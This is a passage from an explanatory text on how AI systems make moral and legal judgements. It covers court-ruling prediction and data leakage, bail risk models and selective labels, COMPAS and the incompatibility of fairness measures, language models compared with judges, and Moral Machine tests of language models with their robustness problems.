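Normative answers can also be harsher than factual ones. Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024), in *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*, showed three older models 928 home surveillance videos, 39% of which showed a crime according to human annotators. When the models were asked whether a crime was happening, the share of yes answers was 0% for Gemini 1.0, 0.5% for GPT-4 and 12% for Claude 3 Sonnet. When they were asked whether to call the police, it was 20% for GPT-4 and about 45% for the other two. The GPT-4 figures exclude its many refusals. Someone may reasonably call the police on suspicion,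 so these answers don't strictly contradict each other. But Claude recommended calling the police in 43% of cases where the annotators saw no crime, so a model's factual answers are a poor guide to what it will recommend.

### What is likely and what ought to happen

Researchers use "descriptive" and "normative" for several contrasts. Balagopalan and colleagues use them to distinguish factual labels from verdicts. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish descriptive annotation, which records each annotator's own beliefs, from prescriptive annotation, in which everyone applies one belief stated in the guidelines. Both kinds of annotation can produce factual labels, because an annotator can decide what counts as hateful without judging whether a post breaks a rule.

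Researchers also distinguish what is likely to happen from what ought to happen. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, use separate tests for fact-based and value-based questions about social groups. Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*, ask both kinds of question about the same case. Their benchmark has 697 pairs of candidates with identical qualifications but different demographic traits, such as race or gender. For a job interview, a model must predict which candidate is likely to be picked and, separately, choose which one should be.

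A model's prediction and its recommendation can appropriately differ. A model may correctly predict that an employer will discriminate and still recommend treating the candidates equally. But the rule links the factual question to the verdict, so a difference between those two labels needs explaining.

Bhargava and colleagues measure how far a model separates prediction from recommendation:

$$\text{separation} = \text{share of equal answers to "should"} - \text{share of equal answers to "likely"}$$

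Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average score, 0.55, because it treated the candidates equally in 79% of its recommendations and about 24% of its predictions. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.52, and GPT-5.5 scored −0.14 because it predicted equal treatment more often than it recommended it. A high score shows only that a model's recommendations and predictions differ, not that its predictions are accurate. *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (2024) compared models' answers with what was statistically likely and found that predictions can also shift towards ideals.

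The scores depend heavily on wording. Removing a single word such as "should" or "likely" from a simplified prompt changed a model's average by up to 0.46. In hiring and housing, the "should" question also included an instruction to select one candidate, which made it close to a forced choice. Without that instruction, GPT-5.5's average rose to 0.02. When the models picked between identical candidates, all six favoured whoever came first in the prompt. The main test always listed the more privileged candidate first, so this order effect could look like prejudice. After Bhargava and colleagues averaged over both orders, the remaining demographic preference in hiring was for the marginalised candidate in all six models.

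## Court rulings as training data

Judges usually have to give reasons for their verdicts, unlike the annotators who judged photographs of dogs and meals, and many courts publish their rulings online. Developers use court records to build several kinds of system, which learn different things.

| Use | What the model learns from | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting a ruling | Descriptions of cases and the courts' decisions | The likely decision |
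| Scoring a defendant's risk | Defendants' records and what happened to them later | The probability of a new arrest or a missed court date |
| Recommending or drafting a ruling | Large amounts of general text, some of it legal | A decision with reasons |

Ruling predictors are the only systems here that learn to copy judges' decisions, and those decisions are only partly moral judgements. The European Court of Human Rights makes a moral evaluation when it decides whether cramped prison conditions are degrading, but not when it dismisses an application for arriving late. A risk score estimates what a defendant will do, which is a factual matter. A large language model can write text that reads like a ruling, but its developers did not fit it to any particular court's decisions.

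### Predicting a ruling

For *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights*, Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues (2016) collected 584 cases about three rights: 250 on torture and degrading treatment, 80 on fair trials, and 254 on private and family life. The researchers chose equal numbers of cases with and without a violation, so random guesses would be right half the time.

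Their model counts common words and phrases in the text of each case and groups related phrases into topics. As in the additive rule for Moral Machine answers, each count has a weight, and the model predicts a violation if the weighted sum is high enough. The researchers trained the model on nine tenths of the cases, tested it on the remaining tenth, and repeated this with a different tenth held out each time. Its best version averaged 79% accuracy.

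The court's account of the facts predicted the outcome with 76% accuracy, compared with 62% for the section on legal arguments. Aletras and colleagues saw this as some support for legal realism, the view that judges respond mainly to the facts of a case and to considerations outside the law. The opposing view, legal formalism, is that judges decide cases by applying legal rules. The comparison is weak evidence for either view, partly because more than half of the cases had no section on legal arguments.

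Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2016), in *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court*, used a database in which experts had coded each US Supreme Court case by features such as the legal issue and the court it came from. They used no text from the rulings. They added each justice's past voting, including how often the justice had voted to reverse lower courts and how liberal or conservative those votes were. Their method, a random forest, trains many decision trees on different random samples of the data and averages their predictions. To predict each term's decisions, they trained the model only on earlier terms.

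The model correctly predicted 70.2% of about 28,000 case outcomes between 1816 and 2015, and 71.9% of the justices' votes. Always predicting the most common result of the previous ten years would have been right 67.5% and 66.2% of the time, so the model's lead on case outcomes is less than three percentage points. It has done worse against such simple rules since John Roberts became chief justice in 2005. The model also uses the time between the hearing and the decision, which is not fully known until the day of the ruling.

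Past votes and the court a case came from can help forecast a decision without giving any reason for it. Bex and Prakken (2021) conclude in *On the relevance of algorithmic decision predictors for judicial decision making* that a predictor can help a judge with an individual case only if it gives a legal justification, and that only the justification should matter.

### Facts written after the decision

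A more basic problem with the 79% accuracy on human rights cases is that the court wrote its account of the facts after making its decision. This can cause leakage, where a model's inputs contain information that would not exist when someone needed the prediction. A court that has decided to reject a claim may leave out facts that supported the claim, or mention that the claimant "failed to" prove something. A model can learn to recognise such an account without learning why claims fail.

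Aletras and colleagues used published rulings because they had no access to the original applications. They acknowledged that the court might have tailored its account of the facts to the outcome, but noted that it usually relies on facts that national courts have already established, and that the parties rarely dispute them.

Medvedeva and McBride (2023) extend the objection to the whole field in *Legal Judgment Prediction*. They reviewed 171 papers that claimed to predict court decisions and found that only 12 used suitable data. A lawyer advising a client before a ruling does not have the facts as the ruling will state them. In lower courts especially, the parties often dispute what happened, and witnesses may change their accounts at the hearing. As *Legal Fact Prediction* (2024) points out, a judge usually settles the facts only when deciding the case, so a model given those facts already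 has part of the decision in its input.

*Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications* (Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues, 2021) tested the objection on the human rights court. For some applications, the court publishes a summary of the complaint, often years before it rules. The researchers trained the same kinds of model on these summaries and on the facts in the final rulings for the same cases. The table shows the accuracy of one neural network, H-BERT, and of always guessing "violation".

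| Year of ruling | Facts from the ruling | Summary published earlier | Always guessing "violation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 84% | 68% | 60% |
| 2019 | 92% | 65% | 58% |
| 2020 | 56% | 62% | 67% |

For 2018 and 2019, the model lost most of its advantage over the constant guess when it used the earlier summaries. The researchers had trained it on equal numbers of violations and non-violations, so it could not benefit from violations being more common. The results for 2016 and 2017 were similar to those for 2018, but the researchers could not explain the poor results for 2020.

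Leakage may not explain the whole gap. The earlier summary gives only the applicant's side, while the ruling also covers the government's, so a model given the summary had less information about the case as well as fewer clues to the outcome. The rulings' extra length does not seem to matter, because a simpler model did about as well after the researchers shortened them.

Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, looked for phrases that give away a case's outcome. They studied 33,158 claims to the UK Employment Tribunal, each of which could end in a win, a loss or another outcome for the claimant. One model used 5,000 three-word phrases, and the researchers identified 200 of them, such as "claimant failed to", as likely to reveal the outcome. They scored models from 0 to 100, giving the three outcomes equal weight.

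| Predictor | Score |
|---|---|
| Model using all 5,000 phrases | 62.3 |
| Model using only the 200 giveaway phrases | 56.1 |
| Model trained without the giveaway phrases | 61.6 |
| Law PhD students given the same summaries | about 51 |

Predictions based only on the giveaway phrases were better than the students', so comparing a model with human experts can be misleading. But removing the phrases before training lowered the model's score by less than one point. Watson and colleagues conclude that published rulings can still be useful if researchers check them for leakage. However, the remaining phrases also come from texts written after the decision, so removing obvious clues does not undo the tribunal's selection of facts. The list of 200 phrases is also uncertain, because a language model chose them and a law professor who checked a sample of 30 agreed with its classification only 53%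 of the time.

Language models may also have memorised the outcome of a case from their training data. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (2026) found no sign that models did better on decisions that could have been in that data, but it could not rule out memorisation.

Even a predictor without leakage would reproduce any historical bias in the rulings. Medvedeva and colleagues oppose using their own models to decide cases, partly because the models cannot account for new legal developments. A court that followed the models' predictions could not easily depart from its earlier rulings.

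### Bail and the missing outcomes

Before a trial, a judge may have to decide whether to release the defendant. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, explain that New York law requires judges to base this decision solely on the risk that the defendant will not return to court. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained a model on several hundred thousand New York City cases to predict that risk. Their labels recorded whether released defendants came back, so the model did not learn to imitate the judges.

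The judges' decisions still determine which labels exist, which is known as the selective labels problem. The record shows whether a defendant returned to court only if the judge released them, so nobody finds out what jailed defendants would have done.

Suppose 100 defendants have identical records on paper. A judge releases 60 of them, and six of those miss their court date. The judge may have noticed in the courtroom which defendants had relatives willing to vouch for them and released those, or may have chosen in a way that had nothing to do with risk.

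| | Judge noticed something relevant | Judge's choices were unrelated to risk |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 60 | 60 |
| Released and missed court | 6 | 6 |
| Jailed | 40 | 40 |
| Jailed, but would have missed court | 20 | 4 |
| True risk across all 100 | 26% | 10% |

The records contain only the first three rows, which are the same in both versions. A model trained on these records would estimate a 10% risk of missing court for everyone. If a court relied on this estimate to release all 100 defendants, it would expect 10 to miss court, but in the first version 26 would. More cases from the same judge would not show which version is true.

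Kleinberg and colleagues' solution is to compare lenient judges with strict ones, who see similar defendants because cases are assigned largely by chance. Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each see 100 defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 miss court. The strict judge releases 80, of whom 14 miss court. The researchers start with the lenient judge's 90 and let the model jail the 10 it considers riskiest. If seven of those 10 had missed court, the remaining 80 include 11 who did, three fewer than the strict judge's 14 with the same number of people in jail. The researchers never have to guess what a jailed defendant would have done, because the model only jails people the lenient judge had released.

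The researchers estimated that New York could jail 41.9% fewer defendants without increasing missed court dates, or keep the jailing rate the same and reduce missed dates by 24.7%. These figures come from a simulation in which the model can release people whom judges had jailed, so they depend on assumptions about how those people would have behaved.

Kleinberg and colleagues call the outcome "crime", but in New York they measured mainly missed court dates. According to Posner and Saran, many judges there also consider public safety and the seriousness of the charge, although the law does not allow it. If missing court is the only outcome that counts, a judge who jails a dangerous defendant with a low risk of fleeing looks mistaken. Formalists would say such judges are disobeying the law. Posner and Saran suggest realists might welcome judges considering these other factors as a way to avoid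 absurd or unpopular results. Kleinberg and colleagues show that their model predicts missed court dates better than judges do, but most states ask judges to weigh several factors.

The decision to jail someone also involves a moral judgement that the model does not make. It can estimate that a defendant has a 20% chance of missing court, but it cannot determine whether that risk justifies jailing someone who has not been convicted. Choosing whether to use the same predictions to jail fewer people or to reduce missed court dates is a similar judgement.

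### COMPAS and two meanings of fairness

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Its developer, Northpointe, designed it to predict future offences rather than copy judges' decisions. Its inputs include criminal history and answers to a questionnaire, but not race.

In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation, *Machine Bias*. Its reporters obtained the risk scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who was arrested again within two years. The table below uses ProPublica's published counts and, like the investigation, treats medium and high scores as "higher risk".

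| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Had a new arrest | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| No new arrest, but labelled higher risk | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Had a new arrest, but labelled low risk | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Labelled higher risk and had a new arrest | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

ProPublica stressed the second and third rows. Among people who were not arrested again, COMPAS had labelled black defendants as higher risk almost twice as often as white defendants. Among people who were arrested again, it had wrongly labelled white defendants as low risk far more often than black defendants.

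Northpointe replied that the label meant about the same for both groups, as the last row shows. A judge who saw "higher risk" could expect roughly six in ten such defendants to be arrested again, whatever their race. The company argued that the error rates differed because the groups had different base rates (the overall share of defendants who were arrested again).

Both sides' figures were correct. Researchers call a score calibrated if people with the same score have the same rate of new arrests in each group. Suppose a simpler tool gives only two scores, high and low. In both groups, 60% of people with a high score and 20% of people with a low score have a new arrest. The base rate of new arrests is 50% in group A and 30% in group B.

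| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| High score, new arrest | 450 | 150 |
| High score, no new arrest | 300 | 100 |
| Low score, new arrest | 50 | 150 |
| Low score, no new arrest | 200 | 600 |
| False positive rate | 300 of 500 (60%) | 100 of 700 (14%) |
| False negative rate | 50 of 500 (10%) | 150 of 300 (50%) |

The tool is perfectly calibrated, yet among people who will have no new arrest, those in group A are about four times as likely to get a high score as those in group B. Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 why no adjustment can avoid this kind of conflict. Let p be a group's base rate, v the share of its high scorers who have a new arrest, and FPR and FNR its false positive and false negative rates.

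In a group of N people, Np have a new arrest, and the tool gives a high score to Np(1 − FNR) of them. For each of these correct high scores there are (1 − v)/v incorrect ones. Dividing the number of incorrect high scores by the N(1 − p) people without a new arrest gives

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-v}{v} \times (1-\text{FNR})$$

If two groups have the same v and FNR but different base rates, only the first fraction differs, so the false positive rates must differ too. The exceptions are tools that never give a high score wrongly or never give one correctly. In 2016, Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for scores with many levels. Unless base rates are equal or prediction is perfect, a calibrated score cannot have the same average in both groups among people who reoffend and also among people who do not.

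A court could bring the error rates closer together by setting a higher cut-off for one group, but "high risk" would then mean something different for each group. The choice depends on what the score is for. A judge comparing two defendants needs the label to mean the same for both. But if a high score leads to jail, a higher false positive rate for one group means that more harmless people from that group are jailed. The mathematics shows that a court has to choose between these aims, but not which is fairer.

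The proof takes the base rates as given, but the Broward County base rates counted arrests, which depend on the police as well as on the person. Suppose 40% of people in each of two neighbourhoods commit another offence. If the police catch three quarters of offenders in the first neighbourhood and half in the second, 30% of people in the first and 20% in the second will have new arrests. A score calibrated to arrests will rate the first neighbourhood's residents as riskier, although they offend no more often. This measurement bias also affects the error rates, because a person labelled high risk who reoffends but is never caught counts as wrongly labelled. The arrest records cannot show how much of the gap between the 51% and 39% base rates comes from policing.

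### A language model on the appeals bench

Posner and Saran compared a language model with real judges by repeating an experiment that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had run on 31 US federal judges. Each judge decided an appeal modelled on a real war crimes case. A trial court had convicted a senior officer of helping an army that committed atrocities. The legal question was whether the prosecution had to show that he had "specifically directed" his help towards the crimes.

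The experiment varied the precedent and the defendant. Half of the judges received a precedent (an earlier ruling on the same question) that favoured upholding the conviction, and the other half received one that favoured reversing it. The defendant was either a remorseful Croat who later worked for reconciliation or a Serb who publicly mocked the tribunal. The precedent was legally relevant but not binding, and the defendant's attitude after the war was supposed to be irrelevant.

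Posner and Saran gave the case to OpenAI's GPT-4o 25 times for each of the four combinations. The precedent and the trial ruling were too long for the model, so it used its own summaries of them.

GPT-4o and the judges differed most clearly when the defendant was sympathetic and the precedent favoured upholding his conviction. GPT-4o upheld it every time, while the judges upheld it 40% of the time. In a regression across all the cases, judges were about 35 percentage points more likely to uphold the conviction when the defendant was unsympathetic, and the precedent had no significant effect on their decisions. GPT-4o was about 22 points less likely to uphold when the precedent favoured reversal, and sympathy had no significant effect. The model behaved much like 91 law students who had taken part in an earlier version of the study.

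The judges' written reasons did not mention sympathy. This is a serious problem for using rulings as training data, because the text may omit something that influenced the decision. A model trained on the outcomes could learn to favour sympathetic defendants, and one trained on the reasons could learn to cite precedent as the explanation. Posner and Saran doubt that a democracy would accept AI judges whose stated reasons differed from the actual basis for their decisions.

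They also tried to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges. When they told it that real judges take sympathy into account, sympathy still had no effect on its decisions, but the effect of precedent disappeared. When they asked it to decide as a legal realist, it still upheld the sympathetic defendant's conviction and added policy arguments. They suggest that GPT-4o had learned the official account of judging, in which judges simply apply the law, because that account is so common in its training data.

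Later tests make the finding about sympathy less certain. Posner and Saran ran the experiment another 14 times, using seven models at various settings. In 12 of these runs, the model's decisions were closer to the students' than to the judges'. But four of the eight runs with models that could read the full documents showed a sympathy effect, in one case favouring the unsympathetic defendant. GPT-4o may therefore have ignored sympathy partly because its summaries left out the relevant details. A model could also be closer to the students than to the judges and still differ widely from both. Gemini 3 Pro's rate of upholding convictions differed from the students' by an average of 33 percentage points, and from the judges' by almost 60. All of these models are older than the leading ones of late 2026.

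Posner and Saran argue that GPT-4o must be a worse judge than the professionals, since otherwise students would be better judges too. This does not follow from one case, because students could be better at ignoring an irrelevant detail and still be worse at assessing witnesses or running a trial. The detail may also have been relevant, since a judge might take remorse as evidence about what the defendant had intended. Like Dickerson and colleagues' kidney study, the study also compares many people with one model answering repeatedly.

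### Sentences and the defendant's group

The war crimes experiment cannot separate the effect of sympathy from that of group membership, because the sympathetic defendant was always a Croat and the unsympathetic one always a Serb. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues (2024) isolated one sign of group membership, dialect. They asked several language models to convict or acquit a defendant based on a short text the defendant had written, which had nothing to do with the crime. The models convicted about 69% of speakers of African American English and 62% of speakers of standard American English. This bias is hard to remove by deleting race from the case file, because defendants' own words can reveal their race. The models are several generations old, so the size of the gap may have changed.

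Agreement with judges is a poor test for this kind of bias. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared language models with human judges at sentencing, using the judges' average sentence as the benchmark. Every model came closer to that average than the judges did, which the paper presents as a sign that models can sentence more accurately.

The benchmark favours systems that give middling answers. If three judges would impose two, four and nine years for the same crime, their average is five, and they differ from it by 2.7 years on average. A model that always answers six differs from that average by only one year. Using the model would make sentences more consistent, since they would depend less on which judge heard the case, but it would make them more accurate only if the average is right. If all three judges add a year for defendants from a certain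 minority, the average includes that year, and a model that leaves it out scores worse.

### What courts use now

In 2023, Medvedeva and McBride observed that systems that predict court rulings were not in wide use, despite more than 150 papers about them. Risk scores are more established in American courts. New Jersey's judges have used the Public Safety Assessment since the state largely replaced cash bail in 2017. Wisconsin's judges may consider COMPAS at sentencing, under conditions the state's supreme court set in the Loomis case.

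Language models have spread faster. Althouse (2026), a law blog, quotes a *Washington Post* report that over 60% of surveyed judges had used AI in their work. The blog also raises the question of what counts as "use", which matters because looking up a word is very different from drafting a ruling. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, told the newspaper that AI instantly produces chronologies of events that take his clerks up to an hour, and called it "an extra set of eyes".

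Rodriguez had also told the *Wall Street Journal* that he used AI for some work on a Texas election case. In February 2026, a federal appeals court commented on that interview in a ruling on Texas election law. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026), the court quoted a senator's warning that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment".

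Some judges consult models on the law itself. UChicago Law's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* mentions an appellate judge who asked one what "landscaping" means. Supporters argue that a model trained on a large amount of ordinary writing provides evidence of how people use a word, leaving less to the judge's preferences. Pruss and Allen, in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, call this a false promise. A judge still has to choose the model and the question, and both can affect the answer.

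In *AI-Judicial Simulation*, Akdemir, Lim and colleagues (2026) examine the use of a language model to help write rulings while a human judge keeps control and responsibility. A judge who reads the model's draft before deciding may find it hard to set that draft aside, much as the Moral Machine's visitors may have left the sliders near their suggested positions. If courts publish such rulings, later models may be trained on them without any way to separate the judge's reasoning from the earlier model's.

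## Language models put through the Moral Machine

A general-purpose language model can answer moral dilemmas without being trained on labelled ones. It picks up moral judgements in two stages. First it learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, much of which contains praise, blame or argument. Then people rate its answers, and further training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. The raters judge what a chatbot ought to write, which may differ from what they think is right. Researchers have used the Moral Machine to measure the resulting judgements.

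### Nine effects and one distance

In *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2023) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. A program varied the website's nine attributes at random to generate 50,000 dilemmas and described each one in words. In one example, the car must kill either three elderly people crossing on red or the man, woman and boy inside it. The model had to answer "Case 1" or "Case 2".

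The analysis then treats the model like the website's visitors and calculates the same nine AMCEs from its answers. The distance between the model and the human average is

$$D = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{9} (m_k - h_k)^2}$$

where m is the model's effect for an attribute and h is the global human effect.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made choices closest to people's, and PaLM 2's were furthest away. PaLM 2 slightly favoured sparing smaller groups, so Takemoto asked it for reasons. It often replied that fewer people would die, although more would, so its explanations did not reliably show what had produced its choices.

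D is hard to interpret on its own, so the table shows what four imaginary respondents would score against the human effects given earlier. It also includes some of the 52 models tested in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024).

| Respondent | D |
|---|---|
| Matches the human average on everything | 0 |
| Matches it, but ignores status, fitness and gender | 0.40 |
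| GPT-4 (January 2024 version) | 0.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 to 1.0 |
| Tosses a coin every time | 1.07 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6 |
| Always sides with the majority on the six character attributes and ignores the other three | 1.65 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.0 |

Choosing by coin toss gives a lower D than several of the models have. It also gives a lower D than always siding with the majority, which turns every mild preference into an absolute one. A high D can therefore mean that a model disagrees with people or that it agrees with them too consistently. GPT-4 shows some of the second pattern. Its effects for sparing humans and larger groups were above 0.9, compared with 0.58 and 0.51 for people. Any single person with firm views would also be far from the average.

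The tests also leave out refusals. Takemoto discarded answers that chose neither case, about 5% of GPT-4's answers and 20% of those from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. He dropped the 13-billion-parameter version because it refused almost every time. When ChatGPT or Claude declined, *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* asked the model again to pick one of the options. This makes the test a forced choice for models as well as people, although refusing to rank the victims may be a reasonable response.

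### Ten times the size, a fifth less distance

Bin Ahmad and Takemoto found that larger open models tended to be closer to human judgements, but newer versions were often no closer than older ones. The distance for the 8-billion-parameter Llama doubled from 0.8 to 1.6 between versions 3 and 3.1. The effect of crossing legally on whether GPT-3.5 spared someone was 0.7 in the March 2023 version and roughly zero in later ones. A car that relied on GPT-3.5 would have treated jaywalkers differently after a routine update.

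Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, extended the test to 75 configurations with between 0.27 billion and 1,000 billion parameters. Some were the same model with extended reasoning switched on or off, meaning that it did or did not work through intermediate steps before answering. If S is the number of parameters, the fitted relationship is

$$D \propto S^{-0.10}$$

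Multiplying the size by ten cuts D by about 21% (10^−0.10 ≈ 0.79). Halving D requires about 1,000 times as many parameters (2^10). Size accounts for half of the variation in the logarithm of D (R² = 0.50). A logarithmic curve fits nearly as well (R² = 0.47), so it is risky to extend the line to models larger than those tested.

In the simplest of Takemoto's statistical models, the fitted distance from human judgements falls from about 1.4 at 1 billion parameters to 0.7 at 1,000 billion. It matches the distance for random answers at between 10 and 20 billion parameters. Much of the improvement therefore occurs among small models that are still further from human judgements than random answers would be.

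Extended reasoning helped small models most. Takemoto's coefficients imply that it reduces D by about 30% for a model with 1 billion parameters, 20% at 10 billion and 9% at 100 billion, with no benefit at 1,000 billion. Release date made no detectable difference once he allowed for size, but 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, which left little time for a trend to appear. The sizes of the proprietary models are estimates because their developers do not publish them.

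### When a smaller distance is worse

Takemoto describes the trend as the emergence of more reliable moral judgement. That is true only if matching the average respondent is an improvement, and on some attributes it isn't. The human effect is 0.51 for the number of characters and 0.35 for social status.

| Model | Effect for more characters | Effect for higher status | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches people on both | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0 |
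| Matches people on status, but spares larger groups less often | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Matches people on numbers and ignores status | 0.51 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Matches people on numbers and doubles their preference for high status | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Matches people on numbers and favours low status | 0.51 | −0.30 | 0.65 |

The model with a D of 0.20 favours executives over homeless people as strongly as the website's visitors did and saves fewer lives than they would. It still scores better than the model that ignores status, which ties with one that spares the executive 85% of the time. Training a model to reduce D would teach it the respondents' historical bias.

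The human effects also come from forced choices. When people could choose equal treatment, most wanted cars to ignore status. If models' distances were measured from those answers, a model that ignores status would score zero.

This affects the scores of real models. Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus favoured people of lower status, with an effect of about −0.3, and less fit people, with an effect of about −0.5. These two differences make up roughly 60% of their squared distance from the human average. Favouring homeless people over executives is also unequal treatment, but strict equality would close less than half of the gap on status, and the models would have to favour executives to close the rest.

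Xu, Zhu and Yan tested nine language models on four dilemmas involving protected attributes, in 50,400 trials. All nine had significant biases, and the open-source models favoured marginalised groups more strongly.

Takemoto acknowledges that nobody has shown that a lower D leads to better decisions in practice, and that D measures agreement with one set of respondents rather than a universal standard. He also publishes all nine effects for every model, which are more useful than D because a reader can welcome a stronger preference for saving more people but object to a stronger preference for saving executives.

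### "Case 1" or "(A)"

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated Takemoto's first test and found that the program generating the dilemmas had not distributed the attributes evenly between the two answers. Answering "Case 1" meant sparing the larger group about three times as often as answering "Case 2" did, and the same was true of sparing pets, old people and men. A model that always answered "Case 1", whatever the dilemma, would therefore seem to favour both larger groups and pets about 75% of the time.

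Llama 2 7B was especially sensitive to how the two cases were labelled. When Oh and Demberg changed the labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", the model chose "(B)" in almost every valid answer, and nearly all its apparent preferences reversed.

They then generated a balanced set of dilemmas and tried 16 versions of the prompt, with changes such as different punctuation or swapped options. The largest model in this test, Llama 3.1 70B, gave the same answer to all 16 versions in only 12.6% of dilemmas. A typical change of prompt altered between 16% and 25% of its answers. If those alterations had been independent, the model would have given the same answer every time in only about 3% of dilemmas, so its answers must have been more stable on some dilemmas than on others.

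Results for dilemmas that differed in a single attribute show where the model answered consistently. Oh and Demberg compared its answers to three prompts at a time and counted how often they were not all the same. Coin tosses would give mixed answers 75% of the time.

| Attribute | Llama 3.1 70B gave mixed answers |
|---|---|
| Humans or pets | 16% |
| Number of characters | 22% |
| Social status | 45% |
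| Fitness | 59% |
| Age | 59% |
| Gender | 70% |

The model had a real tendency to spare humans and larger groups. It did little better than chance on gender, so an effect calculated from a single prompt is almost useless for predicting how it would treat men and women if the question were worded differently.

Oh and Demberg conclude that earlier findings about the models' moral judgements are invalid. That seems right for the small models but too strong for the two most stable preferences. Their results also make the scaling law harder to interpret. Takemoto's 2026 study generates its dilemmas the same way as his first, and he expects the trend to run in the same direction with other prompts. But small models were the most likely to choose an option by its label, so D may fall with size partly because larger models respond to the content of the options. That would be an improvement, but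 it would not show that larger models have come to share people's values.

### The same dilemmas in 107 languages

Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, avoided the problem of uneven labels by presenting every dilemma in both orders. They wrote 460 dilemmas in English, used Google Translate to produce versions in 107 languages, and gave them to 19 models. With both orders, this makes 98,440 questions per model. They compared the answers in each language with those of Moral Machine respondents in countries where people speak it.

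Their misalignment score resembles D but covers only the six character attributes. It also uses the share of choices instead of the AMCE, so sparing the larger group counts as 0.755 rather than 0.51. This halves all distances. The maximum score is 2.45. Only three models scored below 0.6, all versions of Llama 3 or 3.1. Choosing at random would score about 0.5 against the global human averages.

The scores were poor partly because many models gave almost the same answer every time. GPT-4o mini, which had the worst score, spared humans over pets in 100% of cases. The researchers had set the models to give their most likely answer, so even a slight preference can be recorded as 100%.

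Jin and colleagues also found that most models do no worse in languages with fewer speakers. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.38 in Chinese, 0.58 in English and 0.68 in Spanish, compared with 0.37 in Luxembourgish and 0.54 in Bosnian. Rewording the questions mattered less than in Oh and Demberg's tests. In 14 of the languages, two Llama 3 models gave the same answer to at least four of five paraphrases 76% of the time, compared with the 37.5% expected by chance.

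A model can score similarly across languages without reflecting how their speakers' views differ. Suppose speakers of one language spare the larger group 80% of the time and speakers of another spare it 60% of the time. A model that answers 70% in both languages misses this difference and is off by 10 points in each. A model that answers 60% in the first language and 80% in the second reverses the difference and is off by 20 points in each. A better test would check whether a model's preference is stronger in the languages whose speakers have the stronger preference.

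A model's judgements can vary with the language of the prompt. Llama 3.1 70B gave more weight to animals in a group of languages that included Georgian, Filipino and Maltese, while in the others it always favoured humans. This could come from something the model learned from Georgian text, or from the translation. Language is also only a rough guide to culture. For example, the test used one form of Spanish for both Spain and Mexico.

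Many researchers suspect that models lean towards Western answers, because most of their training text comes from what PsyPost describes as Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. Takemoto suggests this explains the models' strong emphasis on saving more people, a preference that was stronger in individualistic countries. The explanation is plausible but untested, and an effect above 0.9 is so far beyond the human average that a habit of answering consistently seems at least as likely a cause. D is also a poor measure of a Western lean. Most of the website's respondents were Western, so a model that copied Western opinion would score well.

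### Changes of wording that should matter

In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) tested small edits that, unlike swapping "Case 1" for "(A)", should change a moral judgement. They took 30 scenarios from psychology experiments and changed a few words or even a single letter. Then 374 Americans rated either the original or the edited versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and four language models rated both.

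| Original | Edit | People | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him | to shave him | −2.9 to 0.5 | −3.9 to −3.8 |
| Closing the elevator door on an elderly neighbour | an elderly mosquito | −2.4 to 1.2 | −3.5 to −3.3 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully convicted prisoners | rightfully convicted | 2.6 to −1.4 | 3.9 to 3.8 |
| Trying to find a lost briefcase's owner | its key | 3.4 to −0.5 | 3.6 to 3.7 |

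Between the original and edited scenarios, people's average ratings moved by 2.20 points and GPT-4o mini's by 0.42. On the original scenarios, every model's ratings had a correlation of at least 0.97 with people's. An earlier study had found a similar correlation for GPT-3.5 and taken it as a sign that models might stand in for human participants. On the edited scenarios, the correlations fell to roughly 0.5 to 0.6.

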